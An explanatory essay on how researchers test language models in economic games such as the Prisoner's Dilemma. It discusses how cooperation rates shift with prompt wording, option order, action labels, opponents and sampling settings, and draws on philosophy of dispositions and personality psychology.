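# Measuring whether a language model's strategic behaviour is stable across prompts, opponents and sampling settings

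## How a language model is tested in a game

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested these models in the games that economists use to study people. The researcher describes a situation with players, actions and a payoff for each combination of actions, and asks the model to pick an action. The researcher then concludes from many such picks that the model is, for example, cooperative, unforgiving or fair. That conclusion may be right, or the picks may only reflect the prompt's wording, the other player, or the settings the software used to sample the model's answers.

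### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The game that comes up most often is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment between two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". The words name the actions and imply nothing about motives. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, and Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, both use these payoffs:

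| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 points each | player 0, other 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, other 0 | 1 point each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more points in both cases, so game theorists call it the dominant action. But the same reasoning applies to the other player, and if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by cooperating.

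The order of the payoffs, rather than their exact values, makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the order as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Some definitions also require R to be at least the average of T and S, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Here R is 3 and the average is 2.5.

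In a repeated version of the game, the same two players meet ten times, and each can see all earlier moves. Suppose one player cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its partner did in the previous round. A partner who defects every time earns 5 points once and 1 point nine times, for a total of 14. A partner who always cooperates earns 30. Defection still earns more points within any single round, but against this player, defecting every time earns fewer points over the whole game than cooperating every time.

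If both players know that round ten is the last, there is again an argument for defecting throughout. No punishment can follow round ten, so both defect there, as they would in a single game. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, even after watching the other cooperate eight times in a row. People mostly do not play this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their behaviour in long games of fixed length differs little from their behaviour in games of unknown length, except in the last few rounds. So if a tester announces ten rounds, the theoretical prediction is defection in every round, which human players mostly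 do not follow either.

Some testers don't fix the number of rounds in advance. The tournament in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had one version with exactly 50 rounds and another with a 0.05 probability of ending after each round, for an average of 20 rounds.

The dictator game is simpler and involves no strategy. One player divides a sum, such as 100 tokens, between itself and a recipient who cannot reject the split. A purely self-interested player keeps everything, but people typically give away 20 to 30 per cent, according to Affonso's summary.

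### Opponents with a known rule

The second player in a repeated game can be another model, but then both players' policies (rules for choosing an action, given the game and its history) are unknown. Testers therefore often use a fixed-strategy opponent, a few lines of code that follow a known rule. Five such opponents are common. The last two columns show what a player who always cooperates and a player who always defects would each earn over ten rounds against each opponent, at the payoffs above.

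| Opponent | Rule | Always cooperating earns | Always defecting earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | cooperates in every round | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | defects in every round | 0 | 10 |
| Random | picks either action with probability ½ | 15 on average | 30 on average |
| Tit-for-tat | cooperates first, then copies the player's last action | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger | cooperates until the player defects once, then defects for good | 30 | 14 |

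Tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same here because neither of these two players ever switches between cooperating and defecting. A player who defects in round one and then always cooperates reveals the difference, scoring 29 points against tit-for-tat and 5 against grim trigger.

Affonso used thirteen fixed rules as opponents so that differences between models could not come from opponents that adapted differently. However, the same rule can produce different moves against different models. An opponent that always defects makes the same ten moves against every model, but tit-for-tat copies the model's previous move, so one early defection by the model changes the history it has to respond to afterwards.

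### One round, from prompt to record

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual test set-up in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. They described the payoff table in sentences, added a record of the rounds so far and a question, and sent the model the full text in every round. The invented example below, for round three of ten, also includes a system prompt, the standing instructions that many applications place before the rest of the text.

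| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Answer with the letter of one option and nothing else. |
| Rules | You and one other player each pick K or W, at the same time, for 10 rounds. Both pick K: 3 points each. Both pick W: 1 point each. If you differ, whoever picked W gets 5 and whoever picked K gets 0. |
| History | Round 1: you K (3 points), other K (3 points). Round 2: you W (5 points), other K (0 points). |
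| Question | This is round 3. K or W? |

K is the cooperative action, though the prompt does not identify it as such. Akata and colleagues likewise used the letters F and J to keep the names of the options from influencing the choice. This practice is common but not universal. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Blue and Yellow, and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), which tests models against five fixed strategies, leaves both the name of the game and the opponent's rule out of the prompt. Ye and colleagues, however, name the Prisoner's Dilemma in their basic prompt and label the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect".

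Suppose the opponent in the invented game is tit-for-tat. The tester's program joins the four parts and sends them to the model. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next, perhaps 0.60 for K, 0.39 for W and 0.01 for all the others combined. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. If it draws K, a parser, which is code that searches the reply for a legal option, finds the K and records a cooperation. Tit-for-tat copies the model's defection from round two and plays W. The program looks up the payoffs, adds "Round 3: you K (0 points), other W (5 points)" to the history, changes the question to round four and sends everything again. Nothing else carries over between rounds, so the test also depends on how the tester writes up the history.

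Temperature and the random seed both affect which token is drawn. Temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, a high one makes the probabilities more equal, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. The seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed gives the same sequence of draws, so a tester can replay a random opponent exactly. Testers can also replay the model's own draws if they control the software that samples them.

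Akata and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and asked for a single token. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and Affonso allowed such models up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The software makes a draw for each of those tokens, so the final K or W depends on the reasoning that the earlier draws happened to produce.

Sometimes the parser finds no usable move, for example because the reply discusses both options without choosing one or because the model refuses to play. Ye and colleagues ask once more and count a second failure as a defection. Affonso leaves the game out of the analysis, and reports that such failures stayed below 1 per cent. The choice of rule hardly matters at that rate, but it does matter for a model that often refuses. If 100 one-round games yield 60 cooperations, 30 defections and 10 refusals, counting refusals as defections gives 60 per cent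 cooperation, while excluding them gives 67 per cent. In a repeated game, counting a failure as a defection also adds a move to the history that the model never chose, and a tit-for-tat opponent will retaliate for it.

### The first robustness checks

The 2023 preprint of *Playing repeated games with large language models* covered OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025 added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. These models are now of historical interest, but much of the later research used the study's approach, including its way of checking a result.

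The best-known finding by Akata and colleagues comes from a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round but never again. The researchers called this unforgiving, but acknowledged that constant defection is also the equilibrium when the number of rounds is known. Backward induction does not seem to explain the behaviour, because GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue.

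Akata and colleagues tested whether the prompt was responsible for the behaviour by shuffling the order of the options, replacing the labels F and J with other letters, and paying in dollars or coins instead of points. They also tried two cover stories, explicit goals and longer games. When they varied the labels or currency, both players cooperated in at most a tenth of rounds, except in two variants that paid in coins. They concluded that the behaviour reflected broader patterns and did not depend on individual prompts.

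These checks are fair evidence, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they cover only one finding about one model against one opponent. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again in round three. This change gave GPT-4 new information about the opponent instead of just rewording the prompt, so the result does not contradict the checks. It does mean that GPT-4 was "unforgiving" only when the prompt did not mention mistakes. Several smaller open models that the researchers left out, including Falcon and the smaller versions of Llama 2, picked whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time. A cooperation score for one of those models would mostly have reflected the order in which the tester listed the options.

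### What a cooperation rate counts

A condition is one combination of model, game, prompt, opponent and sampling settings. A run is one complete play of a game under one condition, whether it lasts one round or a hundred. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which the model takes the cooperative action. For a single run of *n* rounds this is

$$\text{cooperation rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[a_t = C],$$

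where $a_t$ is the model's action in round *t* and the bracketed term is 1 for a cooperation and 0 otherwise. Testers then average over runs. Ye and colleagues made 30 runs per condition and treated the run, not the round, as the unit of analysis. That is sensible, because the ten rounds of one run share a history and are not ten separate pieces of evidence.

The conditions behind published rates differ a good deal, even among studies of the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

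| | Akata and colleagues | Affonso | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 10, 8, 5, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 in the standard version | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Action labels | F and J | one of six letter pairs, at random | "Cooperate" and "Defect" in the basic prompt |
| Role given to the model | a player, with no further description | a player, with no system prompt | a competitive player out to maximise its long-term payoff |
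| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Suppose a tester reports that a model cooperates 60 per cent of the time. That figure may depend partly on the opponent. Over ten rounds, a player that strictly follows tit-for-tat will cooperate in 100 per cent of rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, 10 per cent against one that always defects and about 55 per cent against one that plays at random. The figure may also depend on the sampling settings. If a model gives the cooperative move a probability of 0.60 in a one-round game, it cooperates in about 60 per cent of runs at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature 0. The 0.60 is also the model's response to one wording of the rules, which another tester would have written differently. The reported 60 per cent therefore describes one prompt, one opponent and one group of settings, and readers cannot tell from it how much the result would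 change if the tester changed any of them.

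## What it means to say that a model has a disposition

A model's move in any round is a random draw, and the odds of that draw depend on the whole set-up of the test. In symbols, the probability of cooperation is

$$\pi(C \mid m, g, x, h, s),$$

where *m* is the model, *g* the game, *x* the prompt, *h* the history of moves so far and *s* the sampling settings. The opponent has no symbol here because it affects the model only through its moves, which are in *h*. (If the prompt also describes the opponent, that description is part of *x*.) With the model, game, prompt and settings fixed, π is the model's policy.

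A cooperation rate is an average of π over the histories that come up in play. Different opponents produce different histories, so the rate depends on the opponent *o* even when the policy stays the same:

$$r(m,g,x,o,s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(C \mid m,g,x,h_t,s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the histories that *m* and *o* could have produced by round *t*. "This model is cooperative" might be a statement about *r* or about π, and about one model or several.

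### Four claims and what would refute them

| Claim | Example | Would refute it | Would not refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | "Cooperates 70 per cent of the time" over a listed group of conditions | New runs over the same group average 50 per cent | A rate of 20 per cent in one of the conditions |
| Conditional rule | "Returns cooperation" | The model cooperates equally often after a defection and after a cooperation | A low rate against an opponent that always defects |
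| Ranking | "Model A is more cooperative than model B" | B overtakes A when the tester rewords the prompt | Both rates fall by 30 points |
| Trait across games | "Cooperative models are also generous" | Scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma do not predict gifts in the dictator game | Average rates differ between the games |

A reported average should come with a list of the conditions it covers and the weight given to each. Suppose a model cooperates in 95 per cent of rounds against an opponent that always cooperates and in 45 per cent against one that always defects. The average is 70 per cent if the two opponents are weighted equally, but 50 per cent if nine games in ten are against the defector. If a tester reports "70 per cent" without the list, no new result could contradict the claim, because any other figure could come from a different mix of opponents.

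The conditional rule compares $p_C$, the probability that the model cooperates after the opponent has cooperated, with $p_D$, the probability that it cooperates after the opponent has defected. "Returns cooperation" means that $p_C$ is high and clearly above $p_D$. An opponent that always cooperates cannot test this, because $p_D$ can only be measured after a defection. A random opponent both cooperates and defects, so both probabilities can be estimated.

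Two models can keep the same ranking even when their rates of a behaviour change. If rewording a prompt lowers model A's rate from 80 to 50 per cent and model B's from 60 to 30, neither rate is stable, but A is still 20 points ahead. A ranking can also change when both rates are very steady. If the two models are at 61 and 60 per cent, a shift of two points in one of them could swap their order.

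Showing that a trait carries over between games is hard with a single model. Suppose a model cooperates in 70 per cent of rounds in one game and gives away 30 per cent of its tokens in the dictator game. Judging whether those two results are consistent requires either results from other models or a prediction made in advance.

### Stability, repeatability, competence and validity

A result is repeatable if it recurs under the same condition, and stable if it persists when the condition changes. At temperature 0, a model may make the same move in every run but choose a different one when the tester reverses the order of the options. More runs of one prompt give a more precise estimate of how often the model makes each move under that prompt, but no information about how it behaves under a different prompt.

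Competence is the ability to work out the game, for example what each player earns if one defects. A competent model can still be unstable, since it may calculate the payoffs correctly under two cover stories but cooperate under only one. A model can also be stable without being competent. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, two models from 2024, the same questions five times. They measured how often each model repeated its most frequent answer and how often that answer was correct. The two measures were close in mathematics, but when the models predicted the emoji in a tweet, repetition exceeded accuracy by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3. This is a weak test of competence because a tweet often has several suitable emoji, but it shows that a model can be much more consistent than it is accurate.

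The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such answer key. A model that cooperates in a single round may be willing to give up points to benefit the other player, or it may have misread the payoff table. The cooperation rate is the same either way, so a tester has to check the model's understanding separately.

A test is valid if it measures what the tester says it measures. For example, a score is a valid measure of cooperativeness if it rises and falls with cooperativeness, and not with something else that happens to coincide with it in the test.

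### Two imaginary players

If a model always picks the first option listed, whatever the game, and the tester always lists the cooperative action first, the model will cooperate 100 per cent of the time at every temperature, against every opponent and on every rerun. No other model can rank above it. If the generous option is also listed first in the dictator game, the apparent trait will carry over to that game. Of the four claims, only the conditional rule fails, because $p_C$ and $p_D$ are both 1.

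Reversing the order of the options takes the cooperation rate to 0 and reveals the mistake. Shuffling the order at random is a sensible precaution, but it does not reveal the mistake, because the rate becomes a steady 50 per cent against every opponent. A tester who reports only the average will describe a moderately cooperative model, so the tester has to report the rate for each order separately. This model has a very stable disposition to pick the first option, but the test is not a valid measure of its cooperativeness. The smaller open models that Akata and colleagues left out were close to this extreme.

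A model that plays tit-for-tat exactly cooperates in 10 to 100 per cent of rounds in a ten-round game, depending on the opponent, so no single rate describes it. Its rank also depends on the opponent. Compared with a model that cooperates in a random 40 per cent of rounds, it cooperates more when the opponent always cooperates and less when the opponent always defects. Its rule is the same in both cases: $p_C$ is 1 and $p_D$ is 0. The rule can't be used to predict what the model does in the dictator game, because there is no earlier move to copy.

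A fixed policy can also look unstable because the tester is checking for the wrong rule. A grim-trigger player cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Its $p_C$ is 1 against an opponent that always cooperates, but about 0.22 against a random opponent over ten rounds, because it keeps defecting even when the opponent later cooperates. The player's rule is the same in both tests, but describing it takes more history than the opponent's last move.

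### The argument from instability

Minor changes of wording often shift a model's choices, and so can a change of task. Some people conclude that language models have no dispositions of this kind at all. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A disposition shows itself across changes that are irrelevant to it.
2. The model's behaviour shifts under such changes.
3. Therefore the model does not have the disposition.

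The reason for accepting step 1 is largely practical. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in a related one. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier found that models' preferences were coherent enough to fit a utility function, a single scale of how much the model favours each outcome. Ajayi and colleagues reply that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases.

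The test used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one statement, ordered from least to most worth choosing. Each model chose between every version and each of 30 fixed comparison statements, with 20 trials per pair, half of them in reversed order. A model with coherent preferences should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 per cent of the seven-step series without reasoning and 58.6 per cent with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent.

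The standard is strict, since a single trial out of twenty going the other way can fail a whole series, but a model that always picked the first option would still score 100 per cent. It would win exactly half its trials at every step, so its win rate would never fall. Ajayi and colleagues also had models choose between two versions from the same ladder, in both orders, and there the first-option model would be right only half the time. In games, a disposition should likewise predict how behaviour changes as well as when it stays the same. A cooperative model's rate of cooperation should stay the same when the tester renames K and W, and it should not fall when the tester makes defection less profitable.

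A critic could deny that the change in step 2 was irrelevant. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, they gave it a reason to forgive. Labelling the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect" is harder to classify, because the words may suggest what the other player is likely to do. But the order of two options has no bearing on the payoffs or the other player. A critic who says the order was relevant to the model is describing a disposition about order, which does not support the claim about cooperation.

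### Tendencies that do not show

The argument also fails if a tendency can exist without showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses the standard example of a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The wrapped glass would survive a blow, yet many philosophers still call it fragile and say that the packing masks its fragility. An instruction in the system prompt to maximise its own points could similarly mask a model's tendency to cooperate.

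The opposite case is a mimic. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a sturdy styrofoam dish and a person who hates styrofoam so much that they tear the dish apart if they hear anyone strike it. The dish breaks when struck, but it isn't fragile. Test software can also produce mimics. Ye and colleagues' program counted a second unreadable reply as a defection, so a model that often refused to play would look like a defector.

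Some philosophers deny that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without the packing. Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, similarly proposes including the environment in the description, so that a match in a kitchen full of oxygen is disposed to light but an identical match in a vacuum is not. Alternatively, the disposition can belong to the match and its surroundings together. For a language model, that would mean the model plus its system prompt. A claim about that combination is narrower than most testers want to make, because it implies nothing about the same model with a different system prompt, but it may be the useful one for a company that runs a model with one fixed system prompt.

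Hájek's main argument concerns ordinary glasses without packing. A fragile glass might survive a blow because each blow has only a 90 per cent chance of breaking it. Or it might have a strong spot covering a tenth of its surface, and break whenever it is hit anywhere else. Two models can differ in the same way across ten wordings of a prompt. Suppose model A cooperates with probability 0.9 under every wording, while model B always cooperates under nine wordings and never under the tenth. Both average 90 per cent cooperation across the ten wordings. Twenty one-round runs with a single wording would produce about 18 cooperations from A, and either 20 or 0 from B. A tester who used only one wording could describe A fairly well but would get B wrong, whichever wording they used.

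So step 1 is too strong if it requires the behaviour every time. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggest a weaker standard, under which a thing has a disposition if it would respond in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases. By this standard, the glass with the strong spot is fragile because it would break under most blows, and one glass can be more fragile than another. According to Hájek, the glass that breaks by chance is still a problem for this account. If it has a 10 per cent chance of surviving any blow, we can't truly say of any blow that the glass would break, only that it probably would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is also hard to say what a proportion means when the possible cases are infinite and some seem to matter more than others. Testers face the same problem with prompts, because a game can be worded in endless ways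 and they have to decide which wordings to sample.

A more serious worry is that masks and extra conditions can explain away any counterexample. "If struck, the glass would break, other things being equal" may be trivially true, because "other things being equal" can exclude every case in which the glass doesn't break. "The model is cooperative except under unusual prompts" is just as empty if the only sign of an unusual prompt is that the model defected. Testers therefore have to write down the exceptions before the runs, in terms that don't mention the result, and the exceptions have to hold up in conditions that weren't used to write them. The number of exceptions also matters, because a rule with ten exceptions can fit any ten results.

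A claim can meet this standard without describing a model's inner workings. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs, that differed on four graded attributes. A simple statistical model of past choices correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices on new problems. When the language models were the ones naming the attribute that had mattered most, their answer matched the statistical model's only about 61 per cent of the time. A language model's account of its own tendencies is therefore a poor substitute for observing its behaviour.

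### The dispute over human personality

Psychologists spent decades on a similar argument about people, which Walter Mischel set off in 1968 with the monograph *Personality and Assessment*. Researchers had assumed that people keep roughly the same rank order across situations, so that a conscientious person acts more conscientiously than others in most of them. *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (Mischel, 2004) recounts that the evidence had been against this for forty years. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published daily records of how extraverted 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. Many psychologists read Mischel's monograph as an attack on the idea of personality.

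The most widely accepted reply was aggregation. Single acts depend on mood, circumstances and luck, and these influences tend to cancel out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If the typical correlation between two single situations is *r*, the expected correlation between two averages, each over *k* comparable situations, is

$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

With Newcomb's *r* of 0.14 and *k* of 21, this comes to 0.77. Both sides could accept these numbers, which mean that how much a boy talks at one meal poorly predicts how he will behave on a hike, while his average over 21 situations would predict his average over another 21 rather well.

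Averaging results across conditions works for language models too, but it removes only influences that vary between conditions. If every prompt in the test lists the cooperative action first, no amount of averaging will remove the effect of a preference for the first option.

Mischel objected that averaging also discards information about the person. Suppose one man is aggressive towards his subordinates and friendly to his superiors, and another man does the reverse. Their average aggression may be the same, but the difference matters to anyone who works with them. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it does not explain or predict the weather on a given day. They propose that personality lies partly in stable "if ... then" patterns, where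 a person does X in situation A and Y in situation B.

A conditional disposition is informative only if the same pattern across situations recurs on new occasions. Researchers tested this at a summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. The researchers fixed five types of situation, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult, and scored each child relative to what was normal in that situation. They then split the occasions into two separate samples. If departures from a child's own average were only noise, the pattern in one sample should not have predicted the pattern in the other. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning and less so than average when another child was friendly, and this child's two patterns correlated at 0.89. For another child the correlation was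 0.49. These two children are illustrations, not the average result, but the method applies directly to models. A model's profile across conditions can be measured twice, on separate runs, to check whether the two profiles are similar.

Later studies roughly estimated the size of each influence. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* found that when Dutch and Italian students rated their own traits in many situations, differences between people, differences between situations and individual patterns of response to particular situations each accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation. A second study of Dutch students put the figures nearer 20, 12 and 20 per cent. This evidence suggests that people have general traits and that their individual "if ... then" patterns matter about as much.

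### Human cooperation across games and over time

Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) asked whether cooperation is a trait. They recruited Americans online to play several economic games and found that people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. They called this tendency a "cooperative phenotype", meaning an observable and lasting characteristic, whatever mixture of genes and experience produces it. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, repeated the analysis with more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States.

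The correlations were positive but small. Among the Norwegians, giving in the dictator game correlated at 0.22 with contributions in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a shared pot, so the two measures shared about 5 per cent of their variation. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma correlated at 0.13 with the public goods game and at 0.05 with the dictator game, which was not distinguishable from zero. Players made only one yes-or-no choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, about four months after the other two games, so noise in that single choice may partly explain why its correlations were weak.

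The trait does not extend to punishment. In both studies, people who cooperated more were generally no more willing to punish others. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, which covered ten kinds of decision, also found that generosity, trust and trustworthiness were correlated with one another but not with punishment.

Reigstad and colleagues also compared the same people's choices over time. Norwegians who had given nothing in either of the first two games cooperated about 30 per cent of the time four months later, against about 50 per cent for those who had given something and 60 per cent for those who had given everything. In the American data from Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, those who had given nothing cooperated 21 per cent of the time. The researchers also scored each person's stability as 1 minus the difference between their average choices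 on the two occasions, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and found that 70.8 per cent scored above 0.67. This is weaker evidence of stability than it may seem, because 55 per cent would have scored that high if everyone had picked both numbers at random, with every value equally likely.

A language model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change between tests. Running the same condition again four months later therefore checks repeatability, unless the company has since put a different model behind the same name.

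## Presenting the same game in a different format

To find out whether a model's choice depends on how a game is presented, a tester has to change the prompt's text without changing the game, because rerunning the same prompt shows only whether the model repeats its choice. The tester therefore needs a rule for deciding when two texts describe the same game.

### Payoff-equivalent prompts

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, supply such a rule. Suppose player 1 picks action $a_1$, player 2 picks $a_2$, and $u_i(a_1,a_2)$ is what player *i* then earns. A prompt *x* is payoff-equivalent to this game if there is a one-to-one renaming of each player's actions, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, such that

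$$u_i^x(\ell_1(a_1),\ell_2(a_2)) = u_i(a_1,a_2)$$

for both players and every pair of actions. In words, every action has exactly one counterpart in the new prompt, and players who switch to the counterparts of their old actions earn exactly what they earned before.

In the invented game from the first section, K was the cooperative action and W was defection. A prompt that calls them Q and X, lists X first and puts the payoffs in a table is payoff-equivalent to the original prompt. A prompt that swaps the letters, so that K means defection, is also payoff-equivalent. A model that bases its choice on the payoffs should then pick the other letter, so testers compare how often it cooperates, not how often it picks K. A prompt that doubles every payoff is not payoff-equivalent, even though defection is still the dominant action.

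The rule covers only actions and payoffs, so two prompts can satisfy it even if only one mentions that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. That detail made GPT-4 forgive in the study by Akata and colleagues, so a format change has to hold such information constant too. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, similarly distinguish changes of representation, such as turning prose into bullet points, from changes of design, such as a new interaction protocol. Changes of representation are easy to overlook, but changing only the layout of a persona description moved one model's cooperation rate by 76 points and another's by 1.

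### Tables and sentences

The four outcomes of a two-player game can be presented in four sentences or a small grid. The grid is shorter, but its reader has to know whose payoff comes first in each cell. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) gave each player a grid written from that player's perspective, with its own payoff first. The choice of format is harder for larger games, such as the four-player game in *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026), which needs 16 rows, one for each combination of actions.

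Comparing two formats isolates the effect of presentation only if both versions state all the payoffs. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared realistic stories with and without explicit payoffs. With payoffs, choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken matched a Nash equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often, averaged over 14 models. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own action.) Models that saw only the story had to guess the payoffs, so either the added information or the new presentation could have caused the shift.

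### The order of the options

The best evidence on order comes from *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the plain version, neither action is better unless a player can guess what the opponent will do. Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, using every combination of three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters to the actions, and both orders.

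With reasoning switched on, the open model Gemma 4 picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies as the matching player. Qwen3.8 did so in 1,432 and Nemotron 3.5 in 1,438. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Foster sampled less often, did so in 348 to 355 of 360. Across the 12 versions combined, every model chose each action about half the time, as the equilibrium requires. These 2026 models therefore played much like the imaginary player who always picks the first option, but averaging over balanced prompts makes them look like ideal randomisers.

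The order of the actions mostly stopped mattering once the payoffs favoured one of them. Foster made the matching player's prize for one of the two matches four times the prize for the other, and all six models then chose the action with the larger prize in at least 95 per cent of replies. The models had mainly used order to break ties. In the other role, however, Nemotron still chose the first-listed action almost every time. The largest order effects are therefore likely where a model has the least reason to prefer either action, and an order check in one game or role does not rule out order effects in others.

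The order of options can also bias a measure of social value orientation, which scores how much weight a person gives to other people's earnings, based on choices between ways of dividing money. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), reversing the options lowered the average score of Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 Nano but raised that of GPT-5.4, so no single correction would work for all models.

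In some games, the order of the options helps players coordinate. Two players who must pick the same option without talking can both pick the first one if they see the options in the same order. The models in *GT-HarmBench* succeeded 85 per cent of the time in such a game, where guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time. Randomly reordering the options lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reordering leaves the payoffs unchanged, but picking the first option may have been a sensible way to coordinate, so the drop may not be entirely error.

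### The names of the actions

Single-letter names can also affect which action a model chooses. Foster found that when the open models answered without reasoning, Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when it was named J than when it was named F. Akata and colleagues had used those two letters as neutral names. Nemotron preferred Z to W by 48 points. Reasoning almost removed these preferences, with each of the six models choosing either letter between 47 and 53 per cent of the time in every pair. But with reasoning, Nemotron became biased towards the first-listed action, choosing it 82 per cent of the time overall, up from 50 per cent.

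If option A always comes first, a preference for the label A can't be distinguished from a preference for the first option. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) separated the two by listing B first, and the label A still received the extra probability. In the main experiment of *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the cooperative action in the Prisoner's Dilemma is always labelled A and listed first, so either preference would raise the cooperation rate. The paper acknowledges that this problem is unresolved.

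Affonso drew the letters at random for each game and shuffled the order of the options in every round. Affonso argues that any cooperation that remains cannot come from a preference for a label or a position. This claim is too strong, because a hypothetical player that always chose the first option would still cooperate half the time.

Whole words had a much larger effect when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had copies of the same model play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other. They used open models from 2024, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. When the actions were called Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated in 89 to 100 per cent of rounds, even after the researchers removed the game's name and changed the payoffs but kept their ranking. When the actions were called Circle and Square, the rates fell to 52, 36 and 47 per cent. Both copies were given the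 new labels, so part of the fall may come from each copy reacting to the other's defections. Even if the words are reasonable evidence about how the other player will act, the payoffs alone do not explain the high cooperation rates under the original labels.

### Punctuation and the search for extreme formats

Systematic testing of many formats goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They tested models that are now old, such as Llama 2, on classification tasks with correct answers. They generated the formats with a grammar, which is a list of rules. A field such as "Passage: (text)" has a descriptor (the word "Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. The rules allow changes to capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options, but never to the descriptor itself.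 Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors.

The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a group of equivalent formats. Testing every format on every question would take too many model runs, so the search is treated as a multi-armed bandit problem. The program keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy, with its uncertainty. At each step it draws a plausible accuracy for each format from these estimates, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions, and updates that format's estimate. Promising formats therefore get most of the trials. Half the budget goes to finding the best format and the other half to finding the worst.

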